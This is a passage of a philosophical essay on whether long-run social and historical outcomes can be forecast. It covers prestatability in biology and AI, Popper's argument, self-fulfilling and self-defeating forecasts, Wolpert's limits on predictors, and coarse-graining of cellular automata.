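A swim bladder is an arrangement of atoms, and a physicist's phase space already includes every such arrangement, so nothing in evolution seems new in the relevant sense. Longo and colleagues answer that a description in terms of atoms doesn't show which features matter to an organism. They add that most complex things will never exist. There are about 10<sup>260</sup> possible proteins 200 amino acids long, and the universe could not make them all in 10<sup>39</sup> times its present age, even if every particle in it produced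 them at the fastest rate physics allows. This is why history matters so much in biology. But the proteins can still be listed in principle, because they are just the strings of 200 letters in a 20-letter alphabet.

Palessandro (2026) makes the dispute more precise in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*. He takes the microscopic states as given and treats every large-scale description as a way of grouping them. For example, three coins can land in eight ways, which we can group by the number of heads, by whether the first coin matches the third, and so on, for a total of 4,140 possible groupings. Any finite system has a finite number of groupings, so in principle someone could list every variable that could ever be useful. If the system is also deterministic, it eventually repeats itself, like the machine with 300 switches, so someone who searched long enough would find out which of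 the variables ever become relevant. Strictly speaking, everything about such a system is therefore prestatable, though Palessandro adds that the search may need more time, memory or energy than anyone has.

In an infinite system, there are too many groupings for any rule to generate, but nearly all of them are physically meaningless, which limits what this shows. Palessandro therefore considers only the variables that a particular prediction requires. His model amounts to a display that shows 0 or 1, an infinite row of hidden switches that never change, and a controller. At each step, the controller either copies one switch to the display or sets the display to 0. To predict the display, a forecaster needs to know the setting of any switch that the controller is about to copy, and can ignore the other switches.

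If the controller goes through the switches in order, we know in advance when each will matter. In a second version, the controller runs infinitely many programs in parallel, a step at a time, and copies switch n when it finds that program n, given the number n as input, has stopped. Predicting whether a given switch will ever matter then amounts to solving the halting problem, so no algorithm can do it for every switch.

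Palessandro has shown that a complete list of microscopic states doesn't guarantee that we can find out which variables will eventually matter. But the difficulty again depends on unlimited time, since we can find out which switches matter in the first million steps by running the controller for that long. The model also doesn't support Kauffman's view that evolution isn't algorithmic, because the list of switches is complete from the start and the controller follows a fixed algorithm.

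An ideal outside observer who knew the state of every atom could forecast the population in the year 3000 by calculating how the atoms would move and counting the people, without a list of future functions. Longo and colleagues stress that some mutations are quantum events, whose outcomes aren't determined in advance, but the observer could still calculate the probabilities of different histories. This works for any question we can translate into a question about atoms, if the laws of physics hold throughout and computing power is unlimited, but it doesn't help anyone who lives in the society.

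Devereaux and colleagues illustrate the insider's problem by imagining people who live in a two-dimensional "Flatworld". These people can never leave by following Flatworld's rules. To get out, they have to act on a belief that they can't prove from inside it, although an observer in three dimensions could see the way out.

### If evolution isn't an algorithm

Kauffman's argument is hard to combine with the claim that self-revising algorithms make the future unpredictable. If evolution isn't algorithmic, then society isn't a self-revising algorithm, so his argument isn't about such algorithms. If society is a self-revising algorithm, an outsider could in principle compute each new function in advance. Someone unsure which is true can use both arguments, one for each case, but can't count them as two independent reasons for the same conclusion.

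In *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) argue that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable, meaning that their possibilities can be listed in advance. They accept that predicting what these systems will produce has theoretical and practical limits, and that people sometimes find the results creative. But they think true novelty requires the space of possibilities itself to change unpredictably. They find such change in the evolution of the biosphere and in some human art, but not in current AI.

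The way language models produce text supports the view that the possibilities can be listed in advance. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains that a language model builds its text out of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a short program could print them all given enough time.

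But the same list contains almost anything a person could write at that length, including descriptions of machines nobody has invented yet. If we can prestate an AI system's work because we can list the possible texts, we can prestate human writing too. Perhaps the uses people may find for a text matter instead. But then a text by an AI system is as open-ended as a screwdriver, because somebody might find a use for it that nobody foresaw. Either way, the contrast between people and AI largely disappears. Roli and colleagues could answer that a person would have to notice the new use. But a lungfish's lung could evolve into a swim bladder without any lungfish noticing the new use.

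*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) offers a better defence. A program that prints every possible text needs very little information, because it doesn't reject anything. The paper defines open-ended intelligence as choosing one path through the possibilities, and argues that a fixed, closed system cannot by itself follow a path on which every step adds information that can't be compressed into the earlier history. This is plausible for a deterministic program, since its code and the number of steps determine everything it has done. But AI systems in everyday use are not closed, because people keep giving them new questions and data. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* describes another source of variation, low-level numerical noise that a neural network amplifies into unpredictable behaviour, and treats it as a possible basis for genuine novelty. Noise makes it harder to predict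 which text will appear, but it doesn't add any texts to the list, so the possibilities can still be listed in advance.

### The economy and its critics

Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economics for a creative world*, apply the argument to economics. They object to models that describe the whole economy with one set of equations plus random errors. These models need a fixed list of variables, such as the prices and quantities of particular goods, but new goods keep changing the list. For example, mainframe computers and the chip enabled the personal computer, which enabled word processing, and eventually people were selling things on the web. They say each step enabled the next without causing it. They think such novelty comes from the economic system as a whole, so it doesn't depend on exceptional individuals who create things from nothing.

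In one of four published comments on the article, Ulrich Witt objected that it denied that everything has a cause. The authors replied that cause and effect still operate in the economy, and that they reject only the idea that the past already contains the whole future. But they also admitted to challenging the view that nothing happens without a cause, or at least the view that people can always find the cause beforehand. A limit on forecasting requires rejecting only the second view. A historian may work out afterwards why the personal computer succeeded, even if nobody could have worked it out in 1950.

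John Foster thought that Koppl and colleagues had dismissed mathematics too quickly and had been too soft on mainstream economists. They replied that they were happy to use some mathematics, including network theory. Colander (2014), in *Creative economics for a creative world*, thought that they had been too hard on the mainstream, which in his view already recognizes that the economy evolves and already adapts its own methods as new ones become available. He preferred the narrower complaint that mainstream economists try to be too scientific, and suggested treating applied economics as a kind of engineering that looks for the best strategy in a poorly understood situation. Koppl and colleagues answered that one can't call a strategy the best without a given set of options to compare it with. This seems too strong, because people often have to choose among the options they know about and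 can still judge one better than the others.

Longo and his co-authors disagreed about what to do in practice. Longo favoured urgent collective action because of the damage people may be doing to ecosystems, and the reply suggests that rules may be needed for new chemicals that could disrupt hormones. Such a policy relies on a kind of forecast. A regulator may have good reason to expect that some future chemicals will be harmful without being able to name any of them.

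Pavel Pelikan raised the objection that matters most for long-run forecasting. He thought the authors had neglected causes that only make their effects more probable, and that allowing for these would significantly weaken their case that economic change isn't algorithmic. They replied that defining probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes, which generally isn't available here "unless possible events are described only in very general terms". That is a large exception, since it covers statements such as "Fewer than a billion people are alive in the year 3000".

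### A probability for "something else"

Longo and colleagues say that betting on dice is rational because we know the six outcomes, whereas biological randomness has no such list of outcomes to assign probabilities to. A forecaster can always complete a list by adding "something else", but it is harder to say whether they can justify any particular probability for it.

The possibilities can sometimes be listed in advance, but even without a list, we can sometimes estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 beetles in a forest, and 60 of the species turn up only once. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates a 60/1,000, or 6%, chance that the next beetle will belong to a species that isn't in the collection. This works because if we pick one of the 1,000 beetles at random and treat it as the last one caught, the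 chance that its species is missing from the other 999 is exactly 60/1,000. The next beetle's chance of being new should be about the same if it is caught in the same way.

A historian could try this with disasters. If 5 of the 50 worst disasters in a country's history are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind is 10%. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for beetles. It depends on how finely the historian sorts the disasters, since a new disease could count as a new kind of disaster or as another epidemic. The method also assumes that the next disaster comes from the same process as the earlier ones. If people keep inventing technologies that create new ways for things to go wrong, the true chance may be higher, and a self-revising process makes it difficult to know by how much.

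Even a rough estimate of the chance that something unlisted will matter can be useful over short periods. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the population will stay within a certain range if nothing unlisted has a large effect on it. She also thinks there is a 20% chance per century that something unlisted will have such an effect, and has no idea what would happen then. Her probability that the population will be within the range a century from now must lie between 72% (0.8 × 0.9), which assumes that any such effect would take the population outside the range, and 92%, which assumes that none would.

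Over ten centuries, if the chance stays the same and the centuries are independent, the probability of at least one such surprise is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Her probability for the range could then be anywhere from about 10% to 99%, so unlisted possibilities can make a long-run forecast nearly useless even when she can estimate how often they will occur. Some knowledge of their effects would help. If she had reason to think the population would stay within the range half the time even after a surprise, her estimate would be about 54%.

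### Do new uses change the broad outcome?

Some new functions barely change the broad outcome. Longo and colleagues note that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, probably because they faced similar physical and biological constraints. Insects breathe through tracheas and vertebrates through lungs, so a forecaster who expected large animals to find some way of getting oxygen could have been right without foreseeing either organ. Longo and colleagues would object that nobody can measure how likely this convergence was without a list of possibilities. Even if they are right, one can still argue that an active animal would die without oxygen.

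Other new uses can change broad features of the future, not just its details. In the nineteenth century, people used uranium mainly to colour glass and pottery. A list of its uses from that time would have left out reactors and bombs, and the bomb affects how wars end and possibly whether humanity survives. The effect on any broad feature depends on what keeps it in place and whether a new invention could remove that cause.

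Some researchers who build agent-based models, in which many simulated people interact, call societies "wicked" systems. They consider prediction futile beyond the immediate short term once new kinds of things arise from within, though they don't claim that anything about society is formally undecidable. This may be true of particular technologies or political movements, but it is too strong as a general claim. New kinds of things arise all the time, and demographers can still estimate how many 40-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because most of those people are already 20 and living there. A forecast for a thousand years from now cannot start from people who are already alive.

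## Can a society foresee what it will learn and how it will react?

A forecast for a thousand years from now also has to allow for what people will have learned by then and how they will react to the forecasts they hear. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge alone makes history unpredictable. Economists have debated since the 1920s whether a public forecast of human behaviour can be right. Neither argument depends on society being an algorithm or on its possibilities being impossible to list.

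### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can discover a law of historical development and use it to foretell the future. As *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he thought the book had shown only that this was a poor method, and that he had since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation, in the preface of 1957, goes roughly as follows:

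1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, as Popper calls the belief he is attacking, fails.

An essay in Mises Wire calls premise 2 the key step, which seems right, since hardly anyone would deny premise 1. Popper supports premise 2 with the claim that no predictor, whether a scientist or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a laboratory wants to predict on Monday what it will discover on Friday. If it works out the result on Monday, it has already made the discovery, and if the work takes until Friday, the prediction comes too late. Popper applies the same reasoning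 to a whole society of predictors who exchange results.

Popper argued for this claim in a 1950 paper and returned to it in *The Open Universe* (1982). Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in the 1950 paper. The first two are, in essence, that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself. Someone who tried to write down everything she did, including the writing, would have a similar problem. In the third, Popper uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of the information it then holds. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that returns an error message whenever it gets a mathematical question, and that this message would be perfectly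 predictable. They add that Popper himself seems to have admitted that the arguments were not fully convincing.

The laboratory version is simpler and harder to avoid, but it covers only new results, and a society already knows most of what it will know next year.

### The wheel and the Higgs boson

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates Popper's point with an example in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and in doing so invents the wheel. So nobody can predict the invention of the wheel in this much detail before somebody invents it.

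This seems correct, but the prophet could have predicted the kind of discovery and its effect without describing the invention. He could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that people would then trade over longer distances. People could have had decent grounds for this forecast, since moving heavy loads was a common problem and they had already tried sledges and rollers.

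Forecasters can sometimes give a rough date as well. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964. By the time the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, they could say that it would probably settle within some years whether the particle existed, and it did so in 2012. They knew the question, the instrument and roughly how much data they would need, and they could give the answer a probability without knowing it. Similarly, a detective with three suspects might think there is a 50% chance that a DNA test will identify the first. Popper's argument doesn't rule out this prediction about the content of her own future knowledge, because she doesn't claim to have the result already. Such predictions work only when someone has already thought of the possible answers. MacIntyre's Stone Age people hadn't thought of the wheel, so they could have included it only under "something else".

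Some discoveries have more predictable effects than others. A cheap and complete cure for malaria would save children's lives in tropical countries whatever chemical it contained. The effects of learning about the atom, including the bomb, were much harder to foresee.

Popper's argument also applies only to a society predicting itself. In 1900, an engineer from an industrial country could have predicted much of what people in a country without railways or power stations would learn over the next fifty years, because he already knew it. Humanity as a whole has no society more advanced than itself to watch, so this exception doesn't help predict its long-run future.

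### Simultaneous discovery

Peter Turchin, who has analysed data on states and empires for three decades, says Popper's claim about future discoveries is overstated, if not simply wrong. In his view, a discovery needs both a brilliant individual and a society that is ready to accept it. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic principles of heredity in 1865, but other scientists ignored them. In 1900, three researchers rediscovered them and published within two months of one another. Turchin also cites calculus and evolution by natural selection as examples of simultaneous discovery.

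These cases are good evidence that the discoveries didn't depend on one person. If Newton had died as a child, mathematicians would still have got calculus from Leibniz, probably within a couple of decades. But an event can be nearly inevitable without being foreseeable. Turchin doesn't mention anybody who forecast the rediscovery of Mendel's principles, and it is easier to recognize in hindsight that a field was ready. Someone who read Mendel's paper when it came out would have known in detail what other scientists would later discover, but couldn't have known that it would take them 35 years. Simultaneous discoveries may also be unrepresentative. Historians notice when two people find the same thing in the same year, but they can't easily tell when a discovery came fifty years late because nobody happened to look.

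Turchin's examples weaken premise 2 but don't refute it. They suggest that chance and individual genius matter less to the timing of discoveries than people may think. Forecasts may therefore be possible where somebody can measure how ready a field is, as with the Higgs boson. Turchin doubts that anyone can predict societies accurately very far ahead, but he attributes this to chaos, not human creativity.

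### What Popper allowed

Popper thought that some social prediction was possible. In the same preface, he says that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. This weakens step 3 a good deal, because a feature of the future that new knowledge barely affects could still be predictable.

Popper also accepted conditional predictions, which describe what will happen if certain conditions hold. For example, he held that a government cannot introduce tariffs on farm products and at the same time reduce the cost of living. This rules out some combinations of events but leaves open which of the others will occur. To forecast what will actually happen, one also needs to know whether the conditions will hold. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is nearly isolated and its motions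 repeat. Popper thought that society is neither isolated nor repetitive, and that the conditions behind a long-run forecast are therefore likely to change.

Forecasters can, however, assign probabilities to the conditions. If there is a 70% chance that a government will introduce the tariff, there is at least a 70% chance that it will not both leave food untaxed at the border and bring the cost of living down. A long forecast needs many such conditions, and their probabilities usually get less reliable further into the future. This loss of reliability is a reason to use wide intervals, but it is a matter of degree, whereas Popper presented his refutation as a matter of logic.

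### When people hear the forecast

Turchin also cites Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers knew about it and planned their research to keep up, so the forecast helped bring about the progress it described. A forecast is reflexive if people's reactions to it change the outcome it describes.

A reflexive forecast affects people's behavior in ways that can make the forecast true or false. If depositors hear that a bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another, leaving the first one clear. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason.

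Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that this conclusion was too strong. Suppose that 50% of voters would turn out if nobody published a forecast. A pollster who works this out and keeps it to herself will be right. If she publishes a forecast, though, hearing that others will vote makes people more likely to vote, and turnout becomes

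turnout = 0.3 + 0.5 × forecast.

If the forecaster publishes 50%, turnout is 55%, and she is wrong. If she anticipates this and publishes 55%, turnout is 57.5%, so she is wrong again. But if she publishes 60%, turnout is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, or 60%, and she is right. The correct public forecast differs from the correct private one, but both exist.

The formula doesn't have to be a straight line. Turnout is always between 0% and 100%, so it can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. If turnout changes without jumps as the forecast changes, then at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must equal the turnout it produces. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that also covers forecasts of several quantities at once. Grunberg and Modigliani's main example is a forecast of a commodity's price, which depends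 on the price suppliers expect. They concluded that the main difficulty of predicting social events is making a correct private prediction in the first place.

The theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that she would need to know exactly how people will respond, including how far they will believe her. If only half the voters in the example believed the pollster and the rest behaved as if they had heard nothing, her forecast of 60% would produce a turnout of 55%, and the correct forecast would be about 53%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

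There can also be several correct public forecasts of the same event. If depositors believe whatever a respected economist says about their bank, either "The bank will survive" or "The bank will fail" may come true once she says it. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". In his model, a fully believed forecaster can be right in public about a population of trackers even where she could not have been right in private. Because she is then choosing the outcome more than discovering it, her success would not show that it was predictable before she spoke.

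### A public that does the opposite

The fixed-point argument fails if the response jumps. Suppose a voter in a referendum votes no whenever the published forecast of his vote is "yes", and yes whenever it is "no". Then no published yes-or-no forecast of his vote can be right. Rummens and Cuypers show that knowing more about the voter doesn't help. A faster computer doesn't help either, as long as the forecaster has to publish early enough for the voter to react. The structure resembles that of the diagonal argument.

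This doesn't require free will, or even a person. A simple program can read a 0 or a 1 and print the other digit, and its behaviour is completely determined. Rummens and Cuypers add that everyone, including the forecaster, may know what will happen. If she always publishes "no" when she cannot find a correct forecast, she can be certain that the voter will vote yes, but she can't publish that. A secret forecast, or one by an observer outside the universe, can be right. Izolda Takács takes the paradox to show that scientific determinism contradicts itself. This is fair if scientific determinism means that somebody within the world could predict everything in it, but the paradox doesn't show that any event is undetermined.

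A forecast can be correct even when people react against it. If people in a large population become less likely to vote as the forecast turnout rises, so that actual turnout equals 100% minus the forecast, then a forecast of 50% comes true. A single contrary voter defeats the forecaster because he has only two options and switches abruptly between them.

Abrupt switches do happen, especially when a government acts on a forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic. If the published probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many cases. Every probability a forecaster could publish is therefore wrong. But the forecaster can instead publish two conditional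 statements, "There will be many cases without distancing" and "There will be few cases with distancing". Both remain correct when the government reads them and imposes distancing.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home without a government order, the first statement could turn out false, and the forecaster would need to add people's own behaviour to the conditions. As an example of conditional forecasting, they cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution. Conditional forecasting is close to what Popper allowed. For a thousand-year forecast, though, the conditions would have to cover everything people might do in response, and the forecaster may not be able to list it all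 in advance.

It is also unclear how often people want to defeat forecasts of their behaviour. Turchin contrasts judo, where anyone who falls into a pattern gets thrown, with dancing, where partners need to be predictable to each other. He guesses that at least 90% of our day-to-day interactions are more like dancing. But wars and elections may be among the rest, and they affect history out of proportion to the time people spend on them.

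### Forecasts that learn from their effects

Computer scientists study reflexive forecasts under the name "performative prediction", a framework that Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which engineers fit a model to data, the model's use changes the people or events that the data describe, and the engineers have to fit the model again.

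The pollster goes through this cycle when she publishes a forecast of 50%, sees a turnout of 55%, publishes 55% next time and sees 57.5%. Her error halves each time, and she approaches 60% without learning the formula. Researchers call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would do better on the data it produces. They call it performatively optimal if no other forecast would do better when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. In the turnout example, 60% is both.

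Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecast can be right on average and still be almost useless. Suppose an event happens with a probability one percentage point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single published number is right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin each time to choose between publishing 50% and 50.1% will be right on average, because the event will happen about 50% of the time. Her forecast is almost useless because nobody who hears it can tell whether the event will happen. If she always publishes 0% instead, her average squared error, where 0 is perfect, falls from about 0.25 to 0.01, because her forecast makes the event happen only 1% of the time.

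Forecasters who are rewarded for accuracy may therefore have reason to steer events. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring methods don't generally reward correct forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome, and they propose alternatives. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), companies whose predictions are influential enough can also use them to steer people towards more profitable behaviour.

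More encouragingly, Perdomo also proves that a forecaster using known algorithms can always learn to make randomized forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react, provided that the outcomes stay within fixed limits. Unlike the 1954 results, this one holds even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden jump in how people react, as when school counsellors give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success is below some threshold. The algorithms work even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast, so they would still work if the rules of the process changed.

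However, they need many rounds of forecasting and feedback. In the general result, the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. A weather service can make a forecast every day, but someone forecasting the population in the year 3000 gets one attempt and no feedback in time to use it. The coin-tosser example also shows that matching outcomes on average is a weak standard.

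*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) treats the influence of predictions on people as a basic condition of applied machine learning, and argues for continuous work by institutions rather than a search for a stable point. It cites a case from finance in which a formula for pricing options (rights to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price) became more accurate because traders used it. Traders learned a theory about their own behaviour and came to fit it better, so reflexivity can make a society easier to predict as well as harder.

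Reflexivity probably matters less to very long forecasts than to short ones. A published forecast of the year 3000 can change the outcome only if it has lasting effects, and people forget most forecasts within a few years. Warnings of disaster are an exception. A forecast that humanity will die out could turn out wrong because it led people to prevent the extinction.

### Predicting the universe from inside

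The laboratory that cannot predict its own discoveries and the pollster who affects the vote are both part of what they are trying to predict. David Wolpert, who later worked with Harper to model society as a computation, proves a limit that applies to any computer in this position in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*.

Wolpert starts from all the possible histories of the universe. A question, such as "Will this lamp be on at noon?", divides these histories into groups, one for each answer. What someone types into a computer and what the computer displays also divide them into groups. To predict an event correctly, the computer must finish before the event and display the answer whose group contains the actual history. This definition doesn't mention processors or programs, so it also covers an infinitely fast computer, a machine more powerful than any that Turing described,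 or a team of people.

Wolpert proves that no computer can accept every question about the universe or correctly answer every question it does accept. The proof assumes that a second computer of the same power could exist somewhere in the universe. Wolpert thinks this assumption holds for any computer people will ever build.

Two computers, A and B, each answer a question by displaying 0 or 1 at eleven o'clock. Somebody asks A what B will display, and asks B for the opposite of what A will display. At least one must be wrong, because if both were right, their digits would be both the same and different. More data or speed wouldn't change this, and neither would telling one of them the correct answer beforehand, since it would still have to display a digit. The argument doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds even if the universe is finite and deterministic.

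This limit applies in principle to any forecaster inside the universe, but it only rules out being right about everything. The theorem would still hold for a computer that answered all but one of a billion questions correctly. It doesn't show that the wrong answers would be about anything important, and the case of A and B is about what another predictor will display, not what people usually want to know about the year 3000. The theorem also leaves out probabilities. A computer that gave each digit a 50% chance would fail Wolpert's test without having made a bad forecast.

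His results may matter more when forecasters compete. Two generals trying to predict each other's next move are rather like A and B, and can't both be sure of succeeding. But a historian who only wants to know whether the war will last another year doesn't need to predict every move the generals make.

It is hard to draw a pessimistic conclusion from Wolpert's theorems because, by his own account, they apply to the past and present as well as the future. They rule out a computer that is infallible about what has already happened and an instrument that observes the present infallibly. People still rely on archives and telescopes, because a source can be right nearly all the time without being infallible.

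## Can broad features be foreseen when details cannot?

Forecasters who expect to get many details wrong can still try to predict totals and averages, much as engineers use the ideal gas law without tracking individual molecules. Whether this works for history depends on when forecasters can predict them without knowing the details, and on what happens to them when the rules that produce them change.

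### Summaries with rules of their own

Let F be the detailed rule of some process, and let P be a way of summarising its state. The coarse-graining is exact if there is a rule G such that, for every state x,

P(F(x)) = G(P(x)).

Running the detailed rule F for one step and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then applying G, so anyone who cares only about the summary can ignore F and use G.

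For example, let F take a whole number, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 67, 202 and so on. If the summary is whether the number is odd or even, G switches between the two. After a million steps the number has more than 477,000 digits, but we know it is odd, because it started odd and has switched an even number of times.

Many summaries can't be predicted from their previous values alone. Suppose we want to know only whether the number is above 100. Neither 33 nor 34 is, but the next step takes 33 to exactly 100 and 34 to 103, and only 103 is above 100. The two numbers have the same summary before the step and different summaries after it, so no rule can get from the old summary to the new one without more information.

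An approximate G may be good enough for a short forecast, but its errors add up. If odd and even had a 1% chance of failing to switch at each step, the forecast would be right 99% of the time after one step but only about 57% of the time after a hundred, which is little better than guessing.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's search

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) looked for exact summaries of Wolfram's 256 elementary cellular automata. They cut each row into blocks of equal length and tried to replace every block with one new cell, so that the row of new cells would follow a rule of its own. With blocks of four cells and two colours, there are 65,534 ways to do this, excluding the two that give every block the same colour. They also tried summaries with more colours.

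Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained summaries for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some that look random and one, Rule 110, that they regard as provably irreducible. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right, black and white, or both exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether these rules have no such summary or their computers were too slow to find one. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) later used a faster method to search blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new cases in which one elementary rule summarises another, all with blocks of five or six cells. It leaves open how to prove that a search has found every case.

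In the cellular automaton Rule 146, a coarse summary of the pattern can be predicted even though the pattern itself looks random. At each step, a white cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are black. Suppose the cells are grouped in threes, and a block is marked only if all three of its cells are black. Every three steps, a marked block stays marked only if the blocks on both sides are also marked. A solid run of 21 marked blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps and is gone after 33 steps, whatever the surrounding cells do.

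The summary leaves out information that strongly affects the detailed pattern. Changing a few cells at the start can make a difference that spreads without limit, yet the forecast for the solid runs stays correct. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such information relevant. They call information irrelevant if the process soon erases it, so that leaving it out has no lasting effect on the forecast. The drawback of the simple forecast for Rule 146 is that once the solid runs have gone, the summary row stays blank forever, although the detailed pattern may go on changing.

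The result for Rule 110 is weaker than it sounds. One kind of summary that Israeli and Goldenfeld found drops only irrelevant information. With blocks of six cells, it reduces the 64 possible blocks to 63, and what remains is as hard to predict as before. Another kind marks a block of five cells only if they are white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this sequence, so every mark disappears at the first update and none returns. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this prediction trivial. *Prediction* (2010) nevertheless describes Rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable, and so does *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), which concludes that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description. But at the level where Rule 110 becomes easy to predict, nothing changes after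 the first update.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives two more encouraging examples. One is an automaton with 14 colours that can imitate every other automaton. Its designers had left part of the rule table blank, and after Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in, they found a four-colour summary that never changes and shows only where three kinds of lasting structure are. The other is Rule 184, a model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of spaces gives a summary with its own rule. This summary shows the traffic jams but not each car's exact position, which is about as much detail as a traffic planner would want.

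They also argue from numerical experiments that almost every automaton has some exact summary if the blocks are large enough. Many of these summaries are as trivial as the one for Rule 110, but the tendency persisted when they excluded summaries of that type.

### Hayek on patterns

The economist Friedrich Hayek drew a similar distinction for societies. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), he argued that when many variables interact, a theory can often predict the kind of pattern that will appear but not its details. For example, economists can write equations that describe how all the prices in a market depend on one another, but nobody could collect the data needed to solve them. He thought the same was true of biology. The theory of natural selection can't predict which species will evolve, but it does rule some things out. Horses will not suddenly start having winged foals, and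 cutting a paw off every dog for several generations will not lead to puppies born without that paw.

Hayek accepted that predictions of broad features tell us less than those of physics and are harder to refute. They still rule some things out. For example, the birth of a single winged foal would be a serious problem for the theory of evolution.

In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek compared society to a ball game. An observer who knew the rules and each player's attention, perceptions and physical condition at every moment could probably predict the result. An observer who knew only the rules could predict only the general kind of play. This comparison works well as long as the players can't change the rules. In Suber's game Nomic they can, so a spectator who has learned the rules can predict the kind of play only until the next amendment.

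### When the rules change

The rules governing Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata never change, and neither do those governing a gas. If society revises its own rules, a forecaster needs to know whether a coarse description of it will still hold afterward.

Suppose the process that multiplies by 3 and adds 1 replaces this rule with another after 500 steps. If the new rule is "multiply by 5 and add 3", odd and even numbers still alternate, so the forecast remains correct even if the forecaster never learns of the change. If the new rule is "multiply by 3", odd numbers stay odd and even numbers stay even. The forecaster can still predict which will occur, but only by knowing what changed and when. If the new rule is "halve the number and round down", 4 becomes 2 while 6 becomes 3, so knowing that a number is even is no longer enough to predict whether the next one will be odd or even.

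A broad forecast is therefore safe from self-revision if every rule that the process might adopt affects the summary in the same way. The forecaster doesn't have to list those rules if one argument covers them all, and some constraints provide such an argument. For example, every export is somebody's import, so countries cannot all run trade surpluses at the same time, however they rewrite their trade laws. Similarly, a human body uses about 100 watts, so ten billion people need about a trillion watts of food energy under any form of government.

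Other features depend more heavily on which rules are in force:

| Feature | What keeps it in place | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| World exports equal world imports | Arithmetic | Nothing, if the count includes everyone who trades |
| Ten billion people need about a trillion watts of food energy | Physics and human metabolism | People with different bodies |
| States collect taxes | Competition among states, among other things | A state with no rivals and another source of income |
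| A parliament needs 67 votes out of 100 to change its procedure | An earlier vote | Another vote |

The safest forecasts tend to be the least informative. We can't use the rule about exports to predict how much countries will trade or whether there will still be countries. Forecasts based on competition are more informative, but they depend on the competition continuing, which a society can change.

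### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment in which broad features are predictable but details are not. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain and kept them in separate flasks under identical conditions. Every day, his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until they run out of glucose. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample of each population so that they can later thaw the ancestors, mix them with their descendants and see which grow faster. A fitness of 1.5 means that the descendants double 1.5 times while the ancestors double once.

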